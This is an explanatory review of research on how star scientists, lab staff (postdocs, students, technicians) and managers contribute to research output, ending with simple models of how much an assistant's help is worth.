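Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin think that outsiders were simply reluctant to compete with a famous scientist. Articles by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by a statistically insignificant 4% after the death of a less-cited star. The difference was larger when they divided stars by funding, with rises of 18% for better-funded stars and 1% for the others.

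The star's collaborators may also keep outsiders away. Among the more highly cited stars, articles by outsiders increased by 14% in subfields where few or none of the star's collaborators had recently sat on NIH panels, but did not increase where more of them had. Outsiders also entered less often when a subfield's articles were very similar or its authors mostly worked with one another, though these differences were statistically insignificant according to the study.

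This evidence for barriers is weaker than the evidence that newcomers arrived. Deaths are outside events, but a star's fame and the structure of a subfield are not, so subfields with famous stars may have attracted newcomers for other reasons, such as funding. After a death, the number of NIH grants supporting the collaborators' articles in the subfield fell by 23%, while the number supporting other people's articles rose by 12%. Some outsiders may have entered because they could now get funding, whether or not the star had intimidated them.

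Most of the growth occurred in the subfields of stars who died relatively young, which does not fit the popular idea that science advances only when old professors die. But growth was strongest where the star's own work had been losing momentum.

### Gains to a circle and gains to a field

A star can raise collaborators' output without raising the field's, and growth in a field may not increase scientific output overall. After a star's death, the newcomers in the 2019 study published more in the star's subfields and less in others, but no more in total.

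For example, a subfield might have produced 100 articles in a year if the star had lived, 11 of them by collaborators. After the death, the collaborators write two fewer and outsiders write seven or eight more, so the subfield gains about five. But the outsiders would otherwise have written those seven or eight articles in other subfields. Across all subfields, the gain disappears and the collaborators' loss remains, unless they have also moved to other topics. The earlier study of 112 sudden deaths suggests that work on other topics doesn't fully replace the lost articles, since collaborators' total output fell by 5 to 8%.

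A star's help to collaborators may still be valuable despite the figures on displacement, but its net benefit depends on what other scientists would have done with the same posts and grants. Science gains little if a star's co-author wins a grant that would have gone to an equally good scientist, but it gains the whole improvement if a star gives a co-author a better idea and nobody loses a post or a grant. Most of these studies measure the two effects together.

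None of these studies covers AI researchers who leave universities for companies. The results for departures in evolutionary biology suggest that the university would find it harder to recruit good people afterwards. The field may lose less than the university, since the researcher is still working, but that depends on whether the company publishes the results. The move also opens an academic post, though the researcher still competes with others in the field for attention. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, where market signals influence which problems people choose.

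Article counts also don't show whether a subfield is better off without its star. The newcomers' work was highly cited, but nobody knows how good the work they gave up would have been. And the comparison begins in the last years of a star's life, after many of the discoveries that made the subfield worth entering. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin think the stars' contribution over a whole career was probably positive.

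## What postdocs, students and technicians add to a laboratory

The studies of deaths, dismissals and star hires show little about what other people contribute to a star's work. Other researchers have therefore compared each laboratory's staff with the number of papers it publishes. In biology, larger laboratories publish more, and an extra postdoc is associated with about twice as many additional papers as an extra PhD student. Laboratories with more technicians do not clearly publish more papers, though in one study they published more in the most prestigious journals. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational.

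### Group size in British biology

In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) emailed 2,849 research group leaders (principal investigators, or PIs) in British biology departments to ask how many PhD students, postdocs, technicians and other researchers each had, counting part-time and shared staff as fractions. They then looked up five years of papers for the 398 PIs (14%) who replied and had not changed university in that time.

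The average group had 7.3 members: the PI, 3.0 PhD students, 2.1 postdocs, 0.5 technicians and 0.7 other researchers. It had published 22 papers in five years, but individual groups ranged from none to 177. The straight line that best fits the data is

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × members other than the PI

| Group size, including the PI | Calculation | Papers in five years | Papers per head |
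|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.1 + 1.9 × 2 | 13.9 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 10.1 + 1.9 × 6 | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 10.1 + 1.9 × 14 | 36.7 | 2.4 |

Papers per head fall by almost half between the smallest group and the largest, even though each added member brings the same 1.9 papers. This happens because each group has only one PI, who accounts for 10.1 papers in the fitted line. Those 10.1 papers come to about 3.4 per head in a group of three and 0.7 in a group of 15.

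Falling output per head therefore doesn't prove that large groups waste effort. Cook and colleagues checked for waste by fitting curves that could flatten out as groups grew. The curves fitted no better than the straight line, and one predicted 64 papers for a group of 31, compared with 67 on the line. But most groups had fewer than ten members, so Cook and colleagues could hardly have detected problems that arise only in very large ones. According to Grant's *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate*, a preprint of the study put the ideal size for producing well-cited work at 10 to 15 members. The published article reports no such optimum.

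Group size also explains less than a fifth of the variation in the number of papers. The difference in papers between two groups of seven can easily be larger than the difference between an average group of seven and an average group of 15.

The 10.1 papers are probably more than a PI would publish alone, so a PI is probably worth fewer than the five or so other members that figure implies. Cook and colleagues counted members on a single day but papers over the previous five years, so a PI who recently lost half the group appears to have published a lot with a small group. Random errors in group size flatten the line, which lowers the 1.9 and raises the 10.1. If 30% of the variation in reported size were temporary, the corrected line would be roughly 4.9 + 2.7 × members.

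This correction matters for the study's advice to fund more PIs with small groups. On the original line, an extra member is better value than an extra PI only if the member costs less than 19% as much (1.9 ÷ 10.1), and Cook and colleagues doubt that staff are that cheap. On the corrected line the threshold is 55%, and a PhD student might well cost less than that. Cook and colleagues also concede that hiring more PIs would probably lower their average quality.

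### Postdocs and students

Conti and Liu (2015), in *Bringing the lab back in*, had better records of who was in each laboratory. Their complete personnel lists from the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) cover 119 PIs and 5,694 other members from 1966 to 2000. The regressions use 1,482 observations, each for one laboratory in one year, and relate the number of people in each role to the number of papers published that year. A typical laboratory had about five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians.

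The MIT estimates in the table are as reported in *Who to Hire?*, an article by Howie, a staff writer at the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. The British figures are the five-year estimates divided by five.

| One more | Extra papers a year, British groups | Extra papers a year, MIT laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Member of any kind | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Postdoc | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| PhD student | 0.31 | 0.14 |
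| Other researcher | 0.40 | not reported |
| Technician | no significant difference | no observable difference |

In both studies, each postdoc is associated with a little over twice as many extra papers as each PhD student, even though the studies cover different countries and decades. One would expect a higher figure for postdocs, since they have more training and universities select them from among former PhD students.

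The British figures are about twice as high as the MIT ones, perhaps because of collaboration between groups. The average British paper had 9.3 authors, more than the average group had members, so a postdoc could appear on several papers a year without doing most of the work on any of them. When Cook and colleagues counted only the papers that the PI seems to have led, as first or last author, the gap between postdocs and PhD students narrowed and was not statistically significant.

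The two studies disagree about very large laboratories. At MIT, each extra member was associated with a smaller gain in papers than the one before, and beyond 25 members the number of papers fell. "It's not just larger is better," Liu says in Pipette Gazette's *How Big Is Your Lab?*. However, a laboratory of 25 was more than twice the typical size, so the turning point may depend heavily on a few laboratories and on the shape of the fitted curve.

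### Technicians

Cook and colleagues report a p-value of 0.47 for technicians. If technicians made no difference to the number of papers, chance alone would still produce a slope at least this far from zero in 47% of samples. This doesn't show that technicians add nothing. The article gives neither the slope nor its margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the data rule out a useful contribution.

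Technicians' contribution to a group's papers may well not be detectable, because the average group had only half a technician. If a full-time technician added as many papers as a PhD student, about 1.5 in five years, technicians would account for 0.8 of the average group's 22 papers. An effect of this size would be hard to detect, because the standard deviation between groups was 18.8 papers.

PIs also don't get technicians at random. A PI whose experiments involve breeding mice for months needs a technician more than a PI who analyses existing data does, and may publish less for the same effort. The regression would then combine the benefit of the technician's help with the effect of slower research, and the two could cancel out.

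PIs were asked about people in their own groups, so the survey probably missed many of those who run a department's microscopes or write software for the whole university. Such people may help every group in the building, and a comparison between groups cannot detect help that all of them receive.

The MIT result is somewhat stronger evidence that technicians add few papers, since laboratories there had about two technicians each. But Conti and Liu also looked separately at papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, which they call breakthroughs, and found that technicians were "key contributors" to these. Graduate students contributed as much to breakthroughs as postdocs with their own fellowships did, while postdocs without fellowships had no observable effect. Howie reports that one more member of any kind raised the likelihood of a breakthrough paper by 8%, up to a laboratory size of 22.

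Liu suggests that graduate students may be better able to take on long, risky projects. A similar explanation could apply to technicians. A paper in *Nature* may need many more experiments than an ordinary one, so a laboratory with an extra technician might produce a bigger paper instead of a second one.

The British data neither support nor contradict this finding. In those data, only the number of postdocs was associated with more citations per paper, and groups with more PhD students published in journals with slightly lower impact factors. These are averages over all of a group's papers, so a technician could help with one exceptional paper without changing the average much. MIT's biology department was also unusual in that around 15% of its 7,844 papers appeared in the three journals, or about 0.8 per laboratory each year. Its students and technicians may have been unusually good as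 well.

Oettl's small estimate for technical help among immunologists is also compatible with the MIT result, since a laboratory may need a technician for its best work and still be able to replace one who leaves.

### Larger groups at elite universities

American professors at the most prestigious universities publish roughly twice as many papers as those at the least prestigious. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, attribute most of this lead to larger research groups. Their data cover 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines at 262 universities. They define a group paper as one with a non-faculty author who worked at the professor's address, usually a student or a postdoc.

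In 12 of the disciplines, such as chemistry, professors normally publish with a group. They wrote 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in the other 13 disciplines. Counting only papers with no group member as coauthor, they wrote 0.74 a year, compared with 0.78 in the other disciplines. So where groups are the norm, about 60% of a professor's papers had a group member as coauthor. Much of a star scientist's paper count is therefore joint work with junior people.

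Zhang and colleagues then ranked the universities within each discipline and divided them into ten bands of prestige. In the disciplines with research groups, the top band had 4.2 times as many funded graduate students and postdocs per professor as the bottom band. The ratio was 8.2 in biology and 1.4 in psychology. Individual group members were hardly more productive at prestigious universities, publishing only 0.0075 more papers a year for each band up.

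Zhang and colleagues write that the elite advantage is "largely explained" by this extra labour, but their averages support a weaker claim. For each step up in prestige, a professor's group papers rose by 0.06 a year and other papers by 0.04, so group papers make up about 60% of the total rise. That share is presumably higher in disciplines where groups are the norm, since the averages seem to cover all 25 disciplines. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain the rest of the advantage, which comes from papers without any group members.

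They also counted a group's members from the bylines of its papers. This makes groups that publish a lot look larger, because more of their members get the chance to appear. A three-year counting window reduces this problem by capturing 94% of the members who ever publish, but it still misses those who never publish, including most technicians.

### Who appears on the byline

Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by using payroll records. For each PI, they identified everyone paid from that PI's grants between 2013 and 2016, then linked these teams to 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents from 2014 to 2016.

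| Role | Share of all team members | Share who ever appeared as an author or inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 14.9% | 45.7% |
| Postdocs | 8.6% | 25.2% |
| Graduate students | 24.2% | 18.7% |
| Research staff | 35.4% | 8.6% |
| Undergraduates | 17.0% | 2.6% |

Among research staff, men were more likely to appear than women, at 11.0% against 6.6%.

For any single article or patent, the chance that a given team member appeared on it was about 3%. Payroll records don't show who worked on which paper, so Ross and colleagues treated everyone employed by the team in the year before publication as a potential author of everything the team produced. A technician who worked on only one of a team's ten papers, and was named as an author on it, would therefore have a rate of just 10%, despite being credited on every paper they worked on.

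A survey in the same study gives more direct evidence of missing credit. Among 2,660 scientists, 43% of women and 38% of men said they had been left off a paper to which they had contributed. The most common explanation was that others had underestimated their work. But 38% of the men and 25% of the women who gave a reason said their contribution had not justified authorship, so not every omission was unfair. The survey went only to people who had published, so it missed staff who had never been named as an author.

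These omissions affect research on laboratories as well as careers. Conti and Liu warn that anyone who reconstructs a laboratory from its author lists may badly misjudge the resources behind its papers. If technicians are missing from the data, their work appears to have been done by the students, postdocs and PIs who remain.

### Do staff make a PI productive, or does a productive PI attract staff?

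Additional staff probably raise a laboratory's output, and successful PIs probably hire more staff, but a comparison of large and small laboratories cannot separate the two effects. Even if staff had no effect, successful PIs might write 30 papers in five years, win big grants and employ eight people, while less successful PIs might write 15 papers and employ two. Each additional member would then be associated with 2.5 more papers, which exceeds the 1.9 that Cook and colleagues found. A third factor, such as good laboratory management, could also raise both staff numbers and output.

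Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that staff add to a laboratory's output. In disciplines with research groups, professors in departments with more funded labour wrote more papers as last author, the usual place for the head of the laboratory, but not as first author. If this were only because talented professors tend to work in well-staffed departments, one might expect them to write more of both.

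They also studied 778 professors who changed university in mid-career. Some moved to a department with more funded students and postdocs per professor than their old one, and others to a department with fewer. They matched the two groups on discipline, rank, gender, earlier output and earlier group size. Three to four years after the move, those who had gone to better-staffed departments had 0.9 more group members than the others (standard error 0.4).

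This is better evidence than a simple comparison of laboratories, but it indicates only that available labour leads to larger groups. It doesn't show whether larger groups lead to more papers. Professors also choose where to move, and those who plan to expand may look for a department with plenty of students.

In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (2019), Way, Morgan and colleagues used matched pairs of computer scientists to separate the effect of training at a prestigious university from the effect of working at one. They conclude that the place of work, rather than selection, drives productivity. A good department can raise a professor's output by supplying students and postdocs, even if its other professors make little difference. This could reconcile the finding with the German dismissals, after which professors who had lost excellent colleagues published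 as much as before.

A sudden increase in research budgets should provide a cleaner test. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* compared biomedical postdocs before and after the US government's 1997 decision to increase the NIH budget. The researchers expected productivity to rise, partly because postdocs would have more students and staff to support them. The postdocs' output of publications and conference papers changed little, though they spent longer in postdoc positions than people in other fields.

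This result is only weak evidence against the value of support staff, because the study measured papers per postdoc. Laboratories could have used the money to hire more postdocs instead of giving each one more help. Total output could then have grown while output per postdoc stayed the same.

The evidence is even thinner for staff scientists, experienced researchers who work in someone else's laboratory without leading their own group. Kuo (2017), in *Staff scientists find satisfaction in playing the support role*, describes a staff scientist named Spurgeon, whose PI offered her the job partly because he expected administration to take up most of his time. She helps run the laboratory day to day, teaches graduate students experimental techniques and edits their manuscripts. Her work could improve many papers, but some of its value might appear in a regression as the students' productivity.

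Staff scientists and technicians tend to cost more per person than trainees, according to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. The society adds that a fair comparison would have to include trainees' tuition, training and turnover costs, and says the relative productivity of different staffing models still needs study.

Even a perfect causal estimate of what a postdoc adds would compare a filled post with an empty one, not one postdoc with a replacement. The MIT data give a rough idea of how much smaller the second difference might be. Howie reports that a postdoc with a fellowship went with 0.29 extra papers a year and a postdoc paid from a grant with 0.19. (Both numbers are below the 0.31 for postdocs in general, so they presumably come from a different regression.)

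If fellowships go to the stronger candidates, hiring a stronger postdoc instead of a weaker one adds 0.10 papers a year, about a third of what the stronger one adds compared with leaving the post empty. The true difference may be smaller, because fellows bring their own funding and can probably choose better laboratories. But the choice of postdoc may matter much more for papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, since only postdocs with fellowships had an observable effect on output in those journals.

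## What managers add to a team's output

Studies of company managers compare different people in the same job. In a large service company, teams under a very good boss produced about 13% more than teams under a very poor one. Computer game revenue varied more with the project's manager than with its lead designer. The evidence from laboratories is much more limited, and studies of laboratory staff mostly cannot make such comparisons.

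### Separating a manager from the team

A strong team can make a mediocre manager look good. Economists separate the two effects by studying workplaces where the same people work under different managers and alongside different colleagues. In an invented example, Anna serves 12 customers an hour under manager A and 11 under manager B, while Ben serves 9 under A and 8 under B. Anna serves three more customers an hour than Ben under either manager, and each of them serves one more under A. If Anna had worked only for A and Ben only for B, the gap between 12 and 8 could have come from the workers, the managers or both.

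With thousands of people, a regression estimates the contributions of all the workers and bosses at once. The estimates are wrong if people change bosses for reasons connected with how their work is going. For example, if the company moves workers to boss A just as they start to improve, the regression attributes the improvement to A.

The method also compares bosses only with each other. Anna and Ben each serve one more customer an hour under A than under B, but their figures don't show how many they would serve with no boss.

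### Bosses in a service company

Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015), in *The Value of Bosses*, applied this method to a company whose computers timed every customer transaction. Confidentiality rules prevented them from describing the work, but they compare it to jobs like those of call-centre workers or airline gate agents. Their data cover 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses between 2006 and 2010. The average team had nine workers and one boss, and the average worker had four bosses over the period. The bosses mainly taught and motivated people, and had little say over hiring or who did which task.

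The 2014 draft by Lazear and colleagues gives the details. Its main regression is, in slightly simplified notation,

qᵢₜ = α₀ + αᵢ + βXᵢₜ + (d₀ + dⱼ) / N^θ + φᵢⱼ + εᵢₜ

- qᵢₜ is the number of transactions that worker i handles per hour on day t, 10.3 on average.
- α₀ is the output of an average worker, and αᵢ is how much worker i differs from it.
- Xᵢₜ stands for the worker's experience and the date.
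- d₀ is what an average boss adds, and dⱼ is how much boss j differs from that average.
- N is the size of the team, and θ measures how thinly the boss's time spreads over it. If θ is 0, the boss is like a lecturer, who can help any number of people at once. If θ is 1, the boss is like a private tutor, and doubling the team halves the benefit to each worker.
- φᵢⱼ is how well this worker and this boss suit each other, and εᵢₜ is everything else.

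The best estimate of θ was 0.3, so doubling a team would reduce the benefit to each worker by about a fifth.

A boss one standard deviation better than average raised the team's output by 4.74 transactions an hour, or about half a transaction (5%) per worker. Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the team's output by about 12 transactions an hour, slightly more than an extra worker would add.

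In a study by Lazear and colleagues, a worker's own ability affected their output more than their boss did, but each boss affected a whole team. The researchers write that the variation between bosses "dwarfs" the variation between workers, whose standard deviation was 1.33 transactions. They are comparing a boss's combined effect on nine people with one worker's own output.

The study's other well-known figure is that an average boss is worth 1.75 average workers. The method cannot compare having a boss with having none, so Lazear and colleagues assumed that a boss at the 10th percentile is as productive as a worker at the 90th, who handles about 12 transactions an hour. An average boss adds 6 more transactions an hour than a boss at the 10th percentile, for a total of 18, which is 1.75 times the average worker's 10.3. They point out that bosses earned 1.5 to 2 times as much as workers,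 which is consistent with this estimate. But the measured difference between bosses is more useful for career choice, where the comparison is with whoever would otherwise have the job.

These results are fairly credible because of how workers changed bosses. New recruits filled whatever places were free, and later moves mostly balanced the teams or suited people's schedules, although high performers got some priority in choosing shifts. As a check, Lazear and colleagues rated each boss using only experienced workers' output, then looked at the output of new recruits. If the ratings were perfect, a boss rated one transaction better would raise a recruit's output by one transaction. The actual increase was 0.7 to 0.8, a good result, since random error in the ratings would pull it below one.

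Teams that worked faster also tended to get better quality ratings from customers, so good bosses did not increase speed by making service worse. Workers were also 12% less likely to leave in any given period if their boss was one standard deviation better. The quality of a worker's teammates made practically no difference. This resembles the finding for German professors, though these workers served customers on their own and had little reason to depend on each other.

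### How long a boss's influence lasts, and who gains

About 35% of the difference between bosses remained after six months, and 26% after a year. There is no evidence on what the bosses actually did, so the lasting part can't be confidently attributed to teaching, or the rest to motivation. An October 2012 abstract of *The Value of Bosses* said that bosses mainly teach "skills that persist", but the later versions drop this claim and leave the two parts unlabelled for lack of that evidence. The percentages capture only differences between bosses, so if every boss taught the basics equally well, the effect could last for years without appearing in them.

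The percentages may not measure persistence well. The 35% is the spread in the effects of bosses from six months earlier, divided by the spread in the effects of current bosses. This ratio measures persistence only if the bosses with the largest current effects also have the largest lasting effects. A note in the 2013 revision gives the correlation between current and earlier effects as 0.10 at six months and 0.16 at a year. If these are correlations across bosses, those who help most today are barely more likely than others to leave a lasting benefit.

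Good bosses helped strong workers slightly more than weak ones. Lazear and colleagues split bosses and workers at the median and compared the output of each combination. Moving from a worse boss to a better one raised a strong worker's output by 0.07 transactions an hour more than a weak worker's. The whole gain from such a move was roughly 0.8 transactions an hour, so the company would have achieved little by reserving its best bosses for its best workers. It did not give better bosses larger teams, which might have raised output more.

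### Producers and designers of computer games

Handling customer transactions has little in common with research, where people work for months on something that may fail. Developing computer games is more like research. Mollick (2012), in *People and process, suits and innovators*, asked whether a game's success depends more on the people who invent it or on those who manage the project. The designer invents the game and guides the team in making it. The producer manages the team, allocates resources and deals with the rest of the company, and has to deliver the game on time and within budget.

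The figures come from the 2011 manuscript, in which Mollick studied 854 PC games made by 537 producers, 739 designers and 395 companies. The games had total revenue of just over $4 billion, and a typical core team had about 50 people. As in the service company, people worked in changing combinations, which let Mollick separate their effects. The model predicts the logarithm of each game's revenue, controlling for team size, release year, genre, the publisher's experience, and whether the game was a sequel or used a licensed brand. It then divides the remaining variation among producers, designers and companies.

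| Source of variation | Variance (standard error) | Share of the total | Revenue if one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | 0.096 (0.029) | 22.3% | 2.0 times the average |
| Company | 0.092 (0.028) | 21.3% | 2.0 times |
| Designer | 0.032 (0.025) | 7.4% | 1.5 times |
| Everything else | 0.211 (0.022) | 49.0% | 2.9 times |

Each share is a variance divided by the sum of all four, 0.431. The last column is also calculated from the variances. For producers, the square root of 0.096 is 0.31, and 10 to the power 0.31 is about 2. (Mollick does not state the base of the logarithm, but the average of 6.08 makes sense only in base 10.) So a game with a single, very good producer would earn about twice as much as the same game with an average one, if the whole difference is due to the producer.

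Mollick suggests that producers matter so much because they decide which ideas get resources and they help turn a designer's ideas into a realistic plan. A weak producer may fail to get a good design finished.

### Why a share of variance is not a share of credit

The 22% for producers and 7% for designers are shares of variance, which measure how much results differ depending on who does a job. They don't measure how much the job contributes to a game, so they don't show how much credit producers and designers deserve.

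Suppose every designer adds either $9 million or $11 million to a game's revenue, and every producer adds either nothing or $4 million, with equal chances. Designers then add $10 million on average, with a variance of 1, and producers add $2 million, with a variance of 4. Producers account for 80% of the variance but only 17% of the average revenue. If all designers were equally good, they would account for none of the variance, even though no game could be made without them.

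The share of variation that producers explain also depends on whom companies hire. If companies stopped hiring weak producers, that share would fall even though the average producer had improved. Mollick notes that in a study by Bertrand and Schoar, top executives explained less than 5% of the variation in the performance of large American companies. This may be partly because such companies select executives carefully and partly because one person can change little in a huge organisation.

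The variation is still useful for a career decision because it gives an idea of how much better a good producer does than the person who would otherwise have the job. In the invented example, replacing a bad producer with a good one adds $4 million, compared with $2 million for a designer.

Mollick's estimates may overstate the effect of producers, because companies may give their best producers the most promising games. Mollick repeated the analysis with only producers and designers who had moved between companies, since a new employer should know less about them. The producers' share rose slightly to 24.1%. This partly eases the concern, but a producer with several hits probably has a reputation that helps them get a good project at the new company too.

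The difference between producers and designers is also less certain than it looks from the two percentages. The variances differ by 0.064, which is about 1.7 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so the difference is just short of significance at the 5% level. The manuscript does not report a test of this difference.

### An experiment with randomly assigned managers

*How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned managers to teams at random, so that the choice of who works with whom could not bias the results. The 2025 version describes 555 participants, mostly students, at a laboratory in Essex. Each manager led four different teams in turn, each with two workers.

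Each team solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its score was the lowest of its three results. Managers decided who worked on which type of problem and could reassign people at any time. They saw the team's overall score but not which of the three results was lowest, so they had to ask. Weidmann and colleagues predicted each team's score from individual tests that everyone had taken beforehand, then checked whether the same manager's teams consistently did better or worse than predicted.

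A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.28 if one includes the manager's own skill at the problems. Raising the workers' skill by one standard deviation added 0.27. An earlier version of the study, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), reported that good managers had roughly twice the impact of good workers, so the result depends on how one compares them.

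Good managers missed problems about half as often when monitoring the team's progress. Fluid intelligence and a test of how well people allocate limited resources best predicted management skill, but both correlations were below 0.25. Age, sex and personality did not clearly predict skill among managers chosen by lottery.

In half the sessions, the people who most wanted to manage got the job. Their teams scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams with managers chosen by lottery (p = 0.09), and the gap shrank to about 0.10 after the researchers adjusted for other differences. It is safer to conclude that wanting the job was no sign of being good at it than that self-selected managers perform worse, as the published abstract states without qualification.

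Weidmann and colleagues also studied grocery stores in South America, and report that a manager one standard deviation better raises a store's sales by 25%, or $4.1 million a year. This figure is less convincing than the experiment, because they rated managers by their stores' sales and then measured how sales changed when a higher-rated manager arrived. If a store's sales happened to rise after a change of manager, the new manager would get a high rating, and the rise would then count as evidence that good managers raise sales. The skill tests avoid this circularity. Among 94 store managers, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the allocation test had ratings 0.19 standard deviations higher.

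### Management in laboratories

Several of the economists behind this kind of research now study scientific laboratories. *Management in Scientific Labs*, a World Management Survey project by Pierre Azoulay, Raffaella Sadun, John Van Reenen and others, aims to measure the quality of management in American laboratories. It builds on the survey described in *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021), which began almost two decades earlier as a systematic way to measure management practices in organisations. The project team says that knowledge about how laboratories organise their work is "largely limited to anecdotes", and wants to find bottlenecks and improve the training of principal investigators. It does not appear to have published results by late 2026.

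Harvard Business School's *Managing Scientific Research* adapted the same survey for interviews with more than 130 laboratories at Harvard Medical School. Its public description lists the project's questions, including whether management matters in medical research at all, but gives no findings.

For a 2014 discussion paper, Shibayama, Baba and Walsh surveyed biology laboratories in Japanese universities about how the head and the other members divide planning, execution and writing, and related this to each laboratory's scientific productivity. Such a survey can identify practices that go with high output, but the causes are harder to establish. For example, a head may let students plan experiments because the students are unusually good.

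Laboratory heads may have plenty of room to improve as managers. In a *Nature* survey described in MIT Professional Education's *Values-Based Leadership*, two-thirds of laboratory heads had received no training in the past year in managing people or running a laboratory. More than 40% of the other respondents thought their laboratory would do better science if its head had more training in mentoring and management. The second finding is a matter of opinion, however, and people who are unhappy with their boss may overestimate how much training would help.

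### How far the results carry over to research

Some people probably manage researchers much better than others, and this probably affects what the researchers produce. The studies of companies are a poor guide to the size of the effect, and the work in each probably differs from research in a way that matters.

In the service company, a boss could help by getting people to do a familiar task faster. In research, working faster helps less if the problem is the wrong one, so a principal investigator who chooses the problems may have a much larger effect than the 5% per worker found in that company. A research manager, in AI safety or elsewhere, who plans and tracks projects without choosing them may have a smaller effect, especially if the researchers are already experienced and motivated.

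The experiment probably makes coordination look more important than it is in much of science. A team's score was its worst result, so a manager who noticed a neglected task could raise the score immediately. But a research group's reputation may depend mostly on its best result, so a manager who brings every project up to an acceptable standard might do little to improve that reputation. This difference matters less for a single large project, where one missing part can delay everything.

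Game development is the closest parallel to research, with large teams, long projects and a few enormous successes. But game producers often control money and can cut features. A research manager who can only advise has fewer ways to help or harm a team. A game's revenue also depends on things with no obvious equivalent in research, such as releasing the game at the right time.

Measuring the effect directly would be hard because research output varies so much between groups. The British biology groups that Cook and colleagues surveyed averaged 22 papers in five years, with a standard deviation of 18.8. If good management added 5%, a group would publish 1.1 more papers in that time. A simple comparison would need about 4,600 well-managed and 4,600 badly managed groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the survey covered 398 groups in total.

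A study that followed the same groups through a change of manager would need fewer of them, but laboratories rarely change heads. Research managers would be easier to study, because an organisation could rotate them between teams and compare how the teams perform. The organisation would need a measure of progress that is available more often than papers, such as how long projects stall, and would have to show that this measure is related to the quality of the research.

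## When a helper's contribution grows with the researcher's ability

If an assistant makes any researcher 10% more productive, as 80,000 Hours guesses, helping a star is worth far more than helping anyone else. The choice of researcher doesn't matter if the assistant adds the same amount of output whoever they work for. Real jobs are probably somewhere in between. In either case, whoever would otherwise have taken the job might have added much of the same value.

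### Fixed and proportional help

Let A be what a researcher produces without the helper. In an additive model, the helper adds a fixed amount h, so together they produce A + h. In a multiplicative model, the helper raises the researcher's output by a fraction g, so together they produce (1 + g)A and the helper adds gA.

| Researcher's output alone | Helper adds, if h = 0.1 | Helper adds, if g = 10% |
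|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A helper who catches errors in every paper contributes more where the papers matter more, while one who writes a routine manual contributes the same in any laboratory.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives a reason to expect the multiplicative model. It describes work made up of several tasks, where a mistake in any one can spoil the product. Suppose a study is worth 10 if nobody makes a mistake and nothing otherwise, and the only risk is in handling the data. If the helper who does this gets it right 90% of the time, the study's expected value is 9. A more careful helper, who gets it right 99% of the time, raises this to 9.9, a gain of 10%. If the study were worth only 1, the same care would add 0.09 instead of 0.9.

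Careful helpers should therefore work with the best researchers. If one researcher's study is worth 10 and another's is worth 1, giving the careful helper to the stronger researcher produces 9.9 + 0.9 = 10.8, while the opposite arrangement produces 9 + 0.99 = 9.99. In Kremer's model, people who make few mistakes end up working together for this reason. This sorting makes it even harder to separate a star's contribution from that of the star's staff.

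Kremer's theory also assumes that several less skilled workers cannot replace one highly skilled worker, as the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* points out. That is plausible for checking a proof but not for booking flights. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a kind of job in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. An assistant in such a "foolproof" job may still be very useful to a star by freeing up time for research, but two average assistants could provide the same help as an excellent one.

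Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, argues that a more talented leader raises a firm's output by more than the leader's own extra ability, because that talent also makes the people below more productive. By the same reasoning, a principal investigator who picks a better problem makes the work of every student and technician in the laboratory more valuable. A technician can therefore contribute more under a better leader without working any better. Rosen uses the theory to explain why heads of large organisations earn so much, but it gives no reason to pay their assistants in the same proportion.

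These are theories, and the actual effect can be closer to additive. At the service company Lazear and colleagues studied, a better boss helped strong workers only about 9% more than weak ones. If the effect were purely proportional, the gap would have been roughly 20%, judging by how much the workers' own output varied.

### What extra research time is worth

Saving a researcher's time is the usual argument for hiring an assistant. Suppose a researcher spends 25 hours a week on research, and an assistant takes over enough administration to free another 5. Research time rises by 20%, but output need not rise by as much. If output equals ability multiplied by hours to the power α, the gain is

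g = (30 / 25)^α − 1

Ability cancels out, so two researchers with the same hours and the same α gain the same percentage. The stronger one gains more in absolute terms, as in the multiplicative model.

| α | What it means | Gain from 5 extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extra time makes no difference | 0% |
| 0.5 | Output rises with the square root of time | 9.5% |
| 1 | Every hour is equally productive | 20% |
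| 1.5 | Longer hours make each hour more productive | 31% |

The square root gives almost the 10% that 80,000 Hours guessed. An α below 1 makes sense if researchers do their most promising work first or get tired. α could be above 1 for a researcher who needs long uninterrupted stretches to make progress, but only if the assistant frees a whole afternoon rather than ten minutes here and there.

Supervision reduces the research time a helper frees up. If the researcher spends 2 of the 5 hours saved explaining tasks and checking results, the square-root gain drops from 9.5% to 5.8%. The percentage gain is also smaller for people who already have plenty of research time. Going from 50 hours to 55 raises output by 4.9%. Stars who already have good support may therefore gain a smaller percentage than overworked colleagues, although 4.9% of a very large output can still be worth more.

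### When something other than time is the limit

The formula assumes that the researcher can put the extra hours to use. Suppose instead that each experiment needs both time and computing power, and that 25 hours a week are enough for ten experiments a month. With 30 hours there is time for twelve. The gain depends on how many experiments the computers can run:

- If they can run twelve or more, output rises by 20%.
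- If they can run eleven, it rises by 10%.
- If they can run only ten, it does not rise at all.

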